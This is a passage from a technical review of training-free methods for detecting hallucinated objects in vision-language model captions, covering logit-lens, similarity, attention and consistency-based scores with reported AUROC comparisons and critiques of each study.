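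The maximum is useful because a small object may occupy only a few patches, and averaging over the whole image would hide it. Objects also become readable at different layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that patches in layers 26 to 28 often decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. A detector that used only those layers would miss objects that were readable in earlier layers.

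High confidence readings for hallucinated objects are not always random. Park and Li describe a model that hallucinated a handbag in a photograph of a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat looked like one. They also show that internal confidence can be high in the wrong image regions when an object is hallucinated. Their method, GLSim, uses the logit lens only to choose patches, then compares those patches with the object word in a different way.

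Although the score ignores the caption, an absent object can also score high because its name often follows the name of something in the image. *LatentLens* (2026) found that on image patches, the logit lens often gives a plausible next word instead of a description of the patch. On one patch where the paper's own method gave "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because of the phrase "couch potato".

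Names with several tokens add another source of error. If many patches on a ski slope predict "snow", the first token of "snowboard", the snowboard gets a high score whether or not it is in the image. Scoring only the first token would not fix this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that tokens shared by several words add noise.

Real objects can also score too low if the patches predict a more specific word. Jiang and colleagues found the correct COCO category among the top three predictions for 92% of patches showing a toilet, but for only 0.5% of the 11,528 patches showing a person. They suggest that patches showing people predict words such as "skier", "doctor" or "girl" instead. The word "person" could therefore look hallucinated even when the caption is correct.

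### Reading the instruction tokens

Lai and colleagues apply the logit lens to the user's instruction instead of the image. The instruction "Please describe the image in detail." comes after the image, so its tokens can collect information from all the patches through attention. In one of their examples, the instruction tokens gave high probabilities to people, snow and skis, which were in the photograph, and a low probability to a bag that some image patches had wrongly indicated.

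Their Instruction Lens Score has two parts. The first starts with the highest probability that any instruction token gives to the object word:

$$S_{\text{cafe}}(o) = \max_{j} \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U z_j / \tau\big)_o$$

Here $z_j$ is the hidden state of instruction token $j$ at the second-to-last layer. Dividing by $\tau = 10$ makes the probabilities more even, so that one overconfident prediction counts for less. The detector multiplies $S_{\text{cafe}}$ by a measure of how well the object word matches the image:

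$$S_{\text{cls}}(o) = S_{\text{cafe}}(o) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_o, v_k)$$

The vector $h_o$ is the hidden state of the object word in the caption, and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the hidden states of the $K$ patches that predict the word most strongly ($K = 32$ in LLaVA). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The second part compares the object word with the instruction. It takes the four instruction tokens that predict the object most strongly and averages their hidden states to get $\bar z$ and their probabilities to get $\bar p(o)$:

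$$S_{\text{ccs}}(o) = \bar p(o) \left( 2 - \frac{\lVert h_o - \bar z \rVert}{\lVert h_o \rVert} \right)$$

The score is high if these tokens predict the object and their average hidden state is close to that of the object word. The final score is $0.4\,S_{\text{cls}} + 0.6\,S_{\text{ccs}}$, and a low value marks the object as hallucinated.

Lai and colleagues tested five models on 5,000 photographs from each dataset, with these AUROCs:

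| Model | COCO: internal confidence | COCO: Instruction Lens | Objects365: internal confidence | Objects365: Instruction Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.5% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.6% | 85.5% | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 65.1% | 75.1% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.9% | 82.4% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 77.4% |

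Most of the gain on LLaVA comes from $S_{\text{cafe}}$, the simplest part of the method. On COCO, it reached 80.4% alone and 83.9% when multiplied by internal confidence. Stray patches affect $S_{\text{cafe}}$ less because it takes the maximum over a handful of instruction tokens at one layer instead of over 18,432 readings. Each token also draws on many patches, so a single misleading patch has less influence. Averaging over several instruction tokens worked slightly worse than taking the maximum, so the maximum does little harm with so few readings.

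The second part of the score is meant to handle objects that look alike, such as a spoon and a knife made of the same shiny metal. Adding it raised the AUROC on LLaVA from 84.3% to 86.9%. In one example, the full score flagged a hallucinated spoon that GLSim missed.

The method also detected hallucinations better with a longer instruction. When the researchers asked LLaVA to look at the main objects first and then examine the details, the AUROC rose to 89.3%, but the share of object words that were hallucinated also rose, from 22.3% to 25.5%.

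On a version of LLaVA whose further training had cut this share to 6.7%, the AUROC was 80.1%, compared with 67.8% for internal confidence. The remaining hallucinations were apparently harder for both methods to detect. On the original LLaVA, computing the score took about 0.1 seconds per answer, while generating the answer took 1.9 seconds.

Lai and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image. Their AUROC on LLaVA was 83.9%, while internal confidence scored 54.4%, close to guessing. The low score is unsurprising if the detector scores the answer word, because an image patch is unlikely to predict "yes".

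The image patches are sometimes a better source than the instruction tokens. In InstructBLIP, which combines the image with the instruction before either reaches the language model, the patches separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 80%, against 72% for the instruction tokens. Synonyms also remain a problem, because the instruction tokens may predict "sofa" when the caption contains "couch". Unlike internal confidence, the full score depends on the caption, because $h_o$ depends on the preceding text.

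### Checking what the attended patches show

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also apply the logit lens to the image, but only to the patches the model attends to most while writing the object's name. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image peaked in layers 20 to 27 and was about equally strong for real and hallucinated objects, but the content of the attended patches differed. For example, the patches for a real suitcase decoded to tokens such as "suit" and "lug", while those for a hallucinated cell phone did not decode to tokens for a phone.

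Their logit-lens consistency check first treats a word as an object name if its average attention to the image in those layers exceeds 0.15. It then finds the three most attended patches and takes the most probable token for each under the logit lens. Finally, it compares these tokens with the object's name, using a dictionary of word relations or another measure of similarity in meaning. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, the check accepts the object as real; otherwise, it flags the object as hallucinated.

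This uses at most 24 readings (three patches in each of eight layers), so a stray prediction elsewhere in the image has no effect. The word must also be close in meaning to a patch's top prediction, which is stricter than requiring a probability above 0.1. Comparing meanings lets "sofa" support "couch". Word fragments are still hard to handle, because "suit" on its own means something quite different from "suitcase".

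Wang and colleagues tested the check on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 500 COCO photographs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Summed attention to the image | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Logit-lens consistency check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

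The check gives a verdict instead of a score, so it has no AUROC to compare with the other methods. Precision also depends on how many of the tested objects were hallucinated. If only a fifth were, internal confidence would need an AUROC of at least 80% to reach these figures, which is higher than any of the studies above found on this model. The sample was probably closer to an even mix of real and hallucinated objects. In that case, the check wrongly flagged about 22% of real objects, compared with 34% for internal confidence.

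The check depends on attention pointing to the right patches, but Park and Li found that high attention often fell on irrelevant regions. When they chose 32 patches by attention for the local part of GLSim, the AUROC on LLaVA was 66.3%, compared with 78.8% when they chose them with the logit lens. If attention falls on the wrong region while the model names a real object, the consistency check will flag that object by mistake. The check can also miss a hallucination when one object looks like another. If the attended patches show a leather seat but decode to "handbag", the check will accept the handbag as real.

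## Embedding similarity and attention as alternatives to confidence

Token probability and internal confidence are both probabilities over the model's vocabulary, so a high value for one word leaves less for all the others. Similarity and attention scores come from the same run of the model but don't have this constraint. Similarity scores compare the hidden state of the object word with hidden states computed from the image. Attention scores add up the weights that set how much a step draws on the image or on the text already written.

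### Contextual Lens

*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025) presents Contextual Lens, a method designed to fix a weakness of the logit lens. In one example, a model answers "green" to a question about someone's hair, but the green object in the picture is a jacket. The logit lens does not flag the answer, because some image patches predict "green". Contextual Lens uses the hidden state of the answer word, which also contains information from the question and so can represent green hair rather than just the colour.

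The method averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens, computes the cosine between this average and each image patch, and keeps the highest value. Park and Li adapted it to single objects by using only the hidden state of the object word:

$$s_{\text{CL}}(o) = \max_i \cos\big(h_{l'}(o),\, h_l(v_i)\big)$$

Here $h_{l'}(o)$ is the hidden state of the object word after layer $l'$, and $h_l(v_i)$ is the hidden state of patch $i$ after layer $l$. A low score suggests that the object is hallucinated.

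Unlike internal confidence, this score doesn't use the output matrix or the vocabulary. A cup, a plate, a fork and a knife on the same table have to share the next-word probability, but all four can have a high cosine similarity at once. The score depends on the caption, because the hidden state of the object word includes information from the preceding text. It still takes the maximum over all patches, so one misleading patch is enough to make an absent object look real.

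Phukan and colleagues tested the method on short answers to questions about colour, number, written text and the like. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the method's average precision on attribute questions was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the logit lens and 0.81 for guessing. On counting questions, output probability did better (0.96 against 0.89), probably because a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two". The tests left out questions about which objects exist, so the evidence on hallucinated objects in captions comes from other groups that adapted the method.

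### GLSim

Park and Li's own method, GLSim, combines a local and a global similarity. For the local score, the logit lens picks the $K$ patches that give the object word the highest probability at layer $l$. The score is their average cosine with the object word:

$$s_{\text{local}}(o) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{v_i \in \mathcal{I}(o)} \cos\big(h_l(v_i),\, h_{l'}(o)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(o)$ is the set of chosen patches. The global score compares the object word with the last token of the user's prompt:

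$$s_{\text{global}}(o) = \cos\big(h_l(v, t),\, h_{l'}(o)\big)$$

The vector $h_l(v,t)$ is the hidden state of that last token. Like the instruction tokens that Lai and colleagues use, it can draw on the whole image, and Park and Li treat it as a summary of the scene. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$s_{\text{GLSim}}(o) = w\, s_{\text{global}}(o) + (1-w)\, s_{\text{local}}(o)$$

The settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B are 32 patches, a weight $w$ of 0.6, layer 32 for the image and prompt, and layer 31 for the object word.

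Two of their examples show why they combine the scores. In a photograph of a birthday party, the model named a dining table that wasn't there. The global score was high, probably because cakes and parties often go with tables, but the local score was low because no region looked like a table. In a photograph of a motorcycle whose leather seat resembled a handbag, the local score for "handbag" was high, but the global score was low because a handbag didn't fit the scene.

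Some invented numbers show how the sum helps. Suppose a real object scores 0.45 on both parts.

| Object | Global | Local | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Absent dining table | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Absent handbag | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Each absent object scores higher than the real one on one part but not on the weighted sum. An absent object that fits the scene and resembles something in it could score 0.50 on both parts, and GLSim would then rank it above the real object.

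In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO photographs, the global and local scores together had an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 79.3% for the global score alone and 78.8% for the local score alone. Using only the best patch lowered the combined result to 82.0%. Performance rose with the number of patches up to 32, about 6% of the total, and then fell. Park and Li suggest that too few patches miss part of the object and too many add irrelevant background. MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image vectors, worked best with four.

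The choice of patches also matters. With patches chosen by attention instead of the logit lens, GLSim scored 79.4%, almost the same as the global score alone. Replacing cosine similarity with ordinary distance between the vectors made little difference (84.0%).

The global score also depends heavily on which vector represents the scene. The last prompt token gave 79.3%, the average of all the image patches 71.3%, and the last patch 65.9%. The most useful vector is the one that the language model has already processed together with the instruction. It may reflect what usually belongs in such a scene as well as what the picture shows, which would explain the dining table.

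### Attention to the image

The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) is the name that Jiang, Chen and colleagues give to their training-free score, the object word's total attention to the image over layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}(o) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{l=5}^{18} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(l,h)}(o, v_i)$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}(o, v_i)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on patch $i$, $N$ is the number of patches, and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. Each layer contributes between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and 14. A low value suggests a hallucination.

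Confidence measures how strongly the model predicts a particular word, while SVAR measures only how much attention the model gives the image at that step. Attention to a dog and attention to the wall behind it count equally, even if the word is "dog".

Jiang, Chen and colleagues chose these layers because, in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model attended strongly to the image but the logit lens did not yet produce words that matched the patches. They interpret this as a stage in which the object word collects visual information, before layers 19 to 26 turn it into meaning. In layers 5 to 18, the model attended less to the image for hallucinated objects, and SVAR detected them with an AUROC of 74%.

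The small neural network that Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained on the separate attention values reached 90.2% with the same layers, so summing the values loses much of their information. A network trained on layers 0 to 4 did almost as well (89.6%), so attention differs between real and hallucinated objects in the early layers too, not just the middle ones.

The plain sum is more sensitive to the choice of layers. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA's later layers attend to the image about equally for real and hallucinated objects, so a sum over those layers would be much less useful. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also warn that SVAR may work less well on models such as Shikra, which attends heavily to the image in nearly every layer. Park and Li's results support this, with an AUROC of 70.7% on Shikra and 83.6% on MiniGPT-4.

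### Park and Li's comparison

Park and Li tested these scores against token probability and internal confidence on 5,000 photographs from each of two datasets. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with real objects as the positive class, were:

| Score | COCO AUROC | COCO AUPRC | Objects365 AUROC | Objects365 AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 63.7% | 84.9% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| Entropy | 64.0% | 85.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
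| Internal confidence | 72.9% | 89.3% | 68.7% | 67.4% |
| SVAR | 74.7% | 91.2% | 64.9% | 66.6% |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
| GLSim | 83.7% | 94.2% | 72.6% | 74.6% |

These results come from the GLSim paper's own tests, in which GLSim's settings were chosen on a validation set but the other methods ran with the default settings from their original papers. This probably favours GLSim somewhat. GLSim also came first on the eight other models tested with COCO, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (76.1%, against 70.8% for SVAR) and InternVL3-8B (73.2%, against 68.8%).

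Every method scored lower on Objects365. NLL and entropy dropped by less than one point, internal confidence by about four, and SVAR, GLSim and Contextual Lens by 10 to 12. This put internal confidence ahead of both SVAR and Contextual Lens. NLL and entropy had less room to fall because they were already closer to chance.

Park and Li don't explain the drop. The larger share of hallucinated objects in Objects365 can't alone account for it, because AUROC doesn't depend on that share. One likely reason is that 365 categories require finer distinctions than 80. If annotators label a seat as a stool and it appears in the caption as a chair, string matching counts the chair as hallucinated, even though the image contains something very similar. A score based on visual similarity will then be high for an object counted as hallucinated.

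Denser annotation probably makes the test harder as well. Annotators who mark more objects per image will include more that are small or partly hidden. These count as real when the model names them, but they occupy few patches and may provide little visual evidence. Crowded scenes also contain more things that could resemble an absent object. Testing these explanations would require comparing objects of the same size and category across the two datasets.

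### Attention to the text already written

A model that isn't using the image may be relying on its own earlier words. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure this with the Prelim Attention Score, where "prelim" is their name for the part of the caption written before the object. The score adds up the attention to those words and averages it over the heads of a single layer:

$$\text{PAS}(o) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in \text{prelim}} A^{(l,h)}(o, j)$$

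A high value suggests a hallucination. By default, they use the model's first layer.

Their argument for the score begins with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the image hardly changes the model's prediction of the next word, the model is probably guessing from the text. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues express this as a difference between two entropies:

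$$I(v; Y \mid y_{<t}, t_{\text{ins}}) = H(Y \mid y_{<t}, t_{\text{ins}}) - H(Y \mid y_{<t}, t_{\text{ins}}, v)$$

Here $Y$ is the next token, $v$ the image, $t_{\text{ins}}$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ the caption so far. Strictly, mutual information is the average of this difference over many images. For a single image, the difference can be negative if the image makes the next token harder to predict.

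In the earlier invented example, the entropy after "a cat sleeping on a" was 0.92 nats with the photograph. Suppose it is 2.30 nats without the photograph, about the same as for an even choice between ten words. The image therefore reduces the uncertainty by 1.38 nats. After "next to the dining", the entropy is 0.15 nats with or without the photograph, so the difference is zero whether or not the photograph shows a table. Han and colleagues' score has the same limit.

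The model does not directly provide a prediction for the case without an image, so Hoang-Xuan and colleagues estimate one by running it on the same text with other photographs, one for each object category, and averaging the predictions. On COCO, this takes 80 extra runs, which is too slow for practical use.

The paper then replaces mutual information with attention. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions. Its weights on the image, the instruction, the earlier caption and a marker at the start of the input add up to one, so more attention to the caption leaves less for the rest. But the paper doesn't derive this replacement, and the two quantities differ. An attention weight shows how much of one position goes into the mix at one layer, while mutual information concerns how much the final prediction would change.

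On LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO photographs, PAS had an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 71.7% for the entropy difference it replaces and 76.6% for a variant based on the change in the object's logit. On MiniGPT-4, the logit variant scored higher than PAS, at 88.1% against 85.6%. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that averaging over a limited set of photographs makes the information-based scores noisy.

PAS may also measure something other than reliance on the image. In LLaVA's first layer, low attention to the start marker detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 83.1%, almost as well as PAS, although the marker contains no information about the image. Low attention to the instruction reached 83.9% and low attention to the image 84.1%. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues note that these scores are linked because the attention weights add up to one. But then anything that shifts attention towards the caption,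 including an increase in its length, would produce the same pattern.

Using the first layer also fits poorly with the explanation. The object word's vector does not yet contain information from the image at that point. The attention weights can depend on how well the word matches individual image vectors, but not on what later layers compute about the scene.

### Concentrated and scattered evidence

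SVAR gives the same result whether attention falls on one object or is spread thinly over the whole image. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, argue that a real object should have strong support in a particular region, and they propose two measures of this. Their Attention Dispersion Score works as follows at each layer:

1. Average the attention over all heads and select the 10% of patches with the highest values.
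2. Join neighbouring selected patches into regions and discard very small regions, which may be patches that attract attention for reasons unrelated to the object.
3. Add up the attention in the remaining regions to get $m$.
4. Compute the entropy of the attention over the unselected patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to get $\hat{H}$.

The score is then

$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

If the main regions receive 0.6 of the attention and the scaled entropy elsewhere is 0.8, the score is 0.32. If they receive only 0.1 and the entropy is 0.9, the score rises to 0.81, which suggests a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, attention for a real camera clustered on the camera, while attention for a hallucinated wristwatch was scattered across the photograph. Discarding small regions removes noise, but it could also remove evidence of a real object that covers only a patch or two.

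The other measure, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency, averages the cosine similarity between the object word and the image patches most similar to it, by default the top 5%. It resembles GLSim's local score, but it selects the patches by cosine similarity and takes both vectors from the same layer.

Nguyen and colleagues' full detector requires training a classifier on labelled hallucinations. The classifier takes both measures from every layer as input, or 64 values for a model with 32 layers. With labels from GPT-4o, the best version had an AUROC of 88% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94% on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. Much of this performance depends on combining layers. A classifier using only the dispersion scores reached 85.8% with all layers but 72.4% with layers 6 to 12, the best of the narrower ranges. The paper gives no AUROC for either measure without a classifier, so its results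 don't show how well a simple threshold would work.

### Weighing the image against the text

An absent object can have a high similarity score because it suits the scene, resembles something in the picture or follows naturally from the caption. In *VisER*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these sources of support without training a classifier. Their score has two parts, Visual Evidence and Visual Reliance.

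Visual Evidence starts with the cosine between the object word and the last prompt token, much like GLSim's global score. It then reduces this value if the image patches don't predict the object:

$$\text{VE}(o) = \cos(h_{\text{ctx}}, h_o) \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_i p_i(o)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{ctx}}$ and $h_o$ are the hidden states of the last prompt token and the object word, and $p_i(o)$ is the logit-lens probability of the object at patch $i$. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a multiplier. The scale $\tau$ is the average total on 100 separate images, which need no labels.

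The total can't be negative, so the multiplier is always at least 0.5. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 0.69 for real objects and 0.56 for hallucinated ones. Multiplying the cosine by it raised the AUROC from 72.3% to 83.9%.

Visual Reliance compares support from the image with support from the earlier text:

$$\text{VR} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{img}}}{S_{\mathrm{img}} + S_{\mathrm{text}}}$$

$S_{\text{img}}$ is the average similarity between the object word and the image patches, with more weight on patches that predict the object. $S_{\text{text}}$ is the average similarity between the object word and the ten most similar earlier tokens, or fewer if the object comes very early. Both use cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compute $S_{\text{text}}$ from the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, so it measures whether the words are related,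 not whether the model used them. A knife that is really in the image could score lower because the caption has just mentioned a fork.

The final score combines Visual Evidence (VE) and Visual Reliance (VR) as $\alpha\,\text{VE} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{VR}$, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A low score suggests a hallucination. In a bathroom photograph, hallucinated toothbrushes suited the scene but had low Visual Reliance. In a photograph of a skateboarder, a hallucinated ski had high Visual Reliance, probably because of the person's pose and some poles, but low Visual Evidence. On 500 COCO photographs, Visual Reliance alone had an AUROC of 78.2%, and the combined score had an AUROC of 86.2%.

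Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested how much VisER depends on the image. When they replaced the photographs with a blank image, its AUROC fell to 71.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 61.9% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. A blank image provides no evidence about individual objects, so the remaining performance must come from the words themselves and the text around them. On the 7B model, VisER with a blank image did about as well as NLL with the real photographs (70.3%).

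They also removed the support from earlier text, which reduced Visual Reliance to 50%. They present this as evidence that Visual Reliance measures the balance between image and text. But the result follows from the formula, because when $S_{\text{text}}$ is zero, Visual Reliance is essentially 1 for every object and can't separate them.

### Disagreements between studies

Three of these papers tested overlapping sets of scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO photographs. Their AUROCs were:

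| Score | Park and Li | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 63.7% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| Entropy | 64.0% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Internal confidence | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| SVAR | 74.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4% | – | 70.9% |
| GLSim | 83.7% | 64.1% | 84.1% |
| PAS | – | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| VisER | – | – | 86.2% |

In each column, the study's own method scores highest. The results differ most for GLSim, which scores about 20 points lower in Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' study than in the other two. Chen and colleagues also obtained 83.5% for it, so the lower score probably reflects a difference in implementation. VisER's lead of two points over GLSim is fairly small for a test with 416 hallucinated mentions, where sampling error alone is roughly one point.

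GLSim's results are less stable on newer models. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured 69.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and 67.2% on InternVL3, both about six points below Park and Li's figures. In their tests, PAS scored higher than GLSim on both models (74.0% and 75.4%), and VisER scored higher still (80.1% and 82.5%). They set VisER's layers and weights separately for each model, so part of its advantage may come from that tuning.

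## Consistency across repeated answers and altered images

All the scores so far come from the single run that produced the caption. Running the model again gives a consistency score, which measures how often the model reports the same object across its answers. Three methods produce such a score, and they measure different things. Resampling collects new captions of the same image with the same prompt. Asking again replaces the prompt with a direct question about the object. Altering the input changes the image or the wording to see whether the answer changes too.

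### Resampling a caption

For resampling, the model captions the same image $N$ times, sampling its words instead of using greedy decoding. The score of an object $o$ is the share of captions that name it:

$$\hat q(o) = \frac{\text{captions that name } o}{N}$$

A low share suggests a hallucination. Each caption $y$ has some probability $p(y \mid x)$, the product of its token probabilities, and the share estimates the total over all captions that name the object:

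$$q(o) = \sum_{y \text{ names } o} p(y \mid x)$$

This is the model's overall probability of mentioning the object. The estimate is rough when $N$ is small. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

which comes to about 0.16 for ten captions and a true probability of 0.5. An object that the model names half the time will appear in three or fewer of ten captions about 17% of the time. Now take two objects in different photographs, with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. Ten captions of each photograph put the two objects in the wrong order 12% of the time and leave them tied another 12%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many captions.

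The share of captions that name an object avoids two faults of token probability. "Couch" and "sofa" count as the same object, so synonyms don't split the probability. The share also doesn't depend on where in the caption the object appears. In the earlier example of a cup, a plate, a fork and a knife on a table, each had a next-word probability of 0.25. If nearly all captions name all four, each gets a share close to one.

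The share also gives the absent dining table a lower score than its token probability, which was 0.97 after "dining". If the model writes "dining" in 30% of its captions of that kitchen and never mentions a table otherwise, the table's overall probability is 0.30 × 0.97, or about 0.29. The share is lower because it includes the uncertainty about whether the model writes "dining" at all, which the token probability leaves out.

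But resampling adds no evidence from outside the model's own distribution. With unlimited computing time, we could calculate $q(o)$ from the token probabilities by adding up the probability of every caption that names the object. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) note in *SelfCheckGPT* that a language model built from enough samples converges to the model that produced them. If the model writes "dining table" in 90% of its captions for an image without one, the table will still get a high share however many captions we collect.

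### Origins in text-only models

Manakul and colleagues developed their method for language models whose output probabilities aren't available. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 topics, mostly people, and labelled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. For each passage, they sampled 20 more on the same topic and checked whether these were consistent with the original sentences. Their checks included counting words, using a model trained to recognise contradictions, and asking a language model whether each new passage supported the sentence. The table gives the AUPRC for detecting inaccurate sentences and for detecting accurate ones.

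| Score | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| Average NLL of the sentence | 83.2% | 54.0% |
| Highest NLL in the sentence | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| Rarest word, counted over the samples | 85.6% | 58.5% |
| Contradiction model | 92.5% | 66.1% |
| Asking a language model | 93.4% | 67.1% |

Counting words is the closest equivalent to counting captions that name an object. It did about as well as the token probabilities, as we would expect if both draw on the same distribution. Comparing meanings gave larger gains but required a second model. The best results came from using ChatGPT to check GPT-3's sentences.

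Semantic entropy also compares meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and it has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and take the entropy over the groups.

This is similar to adding the probabilities of "couch" and "sofa", as described earlier, but it merges whole answers. If ten samples include "couch" four times, "sofa" four times and "bed" twice, grouping "couch" with "sofa" lowers the entropy from 1.05 nats to 0.50.

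This example uses the discrete version, which replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the discrete version converges to the full one as the number of samples grows. They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of text-only models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy without grouping.

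Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they can change with the random seed. They say it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake consistently.

### Omission is not denial

These methods work best when every sample answers the same question. If one answer is "couch" and another is "bed", at least one is probably wrong. But a caption that doesn't mention a clock doesn't deny that there is one. A small clock on the kitchen wall might appear in only two of ten captions because most captions describe only the larger objects. If the dining table, which isn't in the image, appears in three, resampling ranks the real clock as more suspicious than the table.

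The share therefore depends on both whether the model represents the object as present and whether a caption is likely to mention it. Asking for longer captions would raise the clock's share, but probably the table's too.

Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with biographies, because a resampled sentence might cover the person's family where the original had covered their profession. They instead split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions. The equivalent for captions is to ask about the object directly.

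### Asking about the object directly

In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a model's caption of a living room included a potted plant and a dining table that were not there. When asked "Is there a potted plant in the image?", the same model answered "No", and it also denied that there was a dining table. Unlike a caption that leaves out the plant, a "No" contradicts the original claim.

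The procedure splits the caption into single facts and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The model answers each question without the earlier sentences in its context that may have led it to write "potted plant". The answers therefore provide information that more captions would not, although they come from the same model and image.

Han, Hao and colleagues checked 100 such questions by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

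| Type of question | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object there? | 94% | 97% |
| Does it have this attribute? | 80% | 82% |
| Is this relation right? | 77% | 74% |

If 20% of the objects in the captions were hallucinated, the figures for objects imply that the question caught about 88% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the real ones. None of the internal scores in the previous sections performs nearly as well.

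It may not work this well in general. If the 100 questions were spread over all three types, each percentage rests on a few dozen answers at most. LLaVA-1.5 also does worse on POPE, a larger set of similar questions introduced by Li and colleagues. POPE asks whether particular objects are in COCO photographs, including some absent objects that often appear in such scenes. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 81.4% of the POPE questions correctly with greedy decoding. The two results aren't directly comparable, because POPE's questions aren't limited to objects the model has named in a caption. Still, an error rate of nearly one in five suggests that the small manual check gave an optimistic result.

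Han, Hao and colleagues went on to use the contradictions as training data, which reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations but is no longer training-free detection.

### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Sampling more answers to the same input only improves the estimate of the model's answer distribution for that input. Changing the input shows how the answer depends on it, which repeated sampling alone can't show.

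*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes the image and the question together. It blurs the image to five different degrees and uses a small language model to reword the question five times, with increasing freedom. It then pairs them in order, from the least blurred image with the most cautious rewording to the most blurred image with the freest. The vision-language model answers each pair, another language model groups the five answers by meaning, and the entropy over the groups is the score. The idea is that a mild blur leaves the content of the image intact, so a well-supported answer should stay the same.

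They tested this on questions rather than captions, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't match the reference answer. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, the accuracy of detection for LLaVA-1.5-7B was:

| What changes between samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary semantic entropy) | 72.5% |
| The question only | 74.3% |
| The image only | 77.1% |
| Both | 82.1% |

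The method scored higher than ordinary semantic entropy for all ten models on all four question sets. But the gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B were much smaller on the two multiple-choice sets, at about 3 and 2 points. The MM-Vet result depends heavily on the settings. Accuracy was between 74% and 76% with three other ranges of blur, and 73% with a larger rewording model. These comparisons all used the same 218 questions, and the published settings gave the best result in each, so some of the ten-point gain probably comes from choosing settings that suited this set.

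The threshold would also need to change for questions about objects. Zhang and colleagues flag an answer if the entropy exceeds 1, but five yes-or-no answers have an entropy of at most 0.67 nats (0.97 bits), which occurs when they split three to two. The method would therefore never flag an answer to "Is there a potted plant in the image?"

### Distorted medical images

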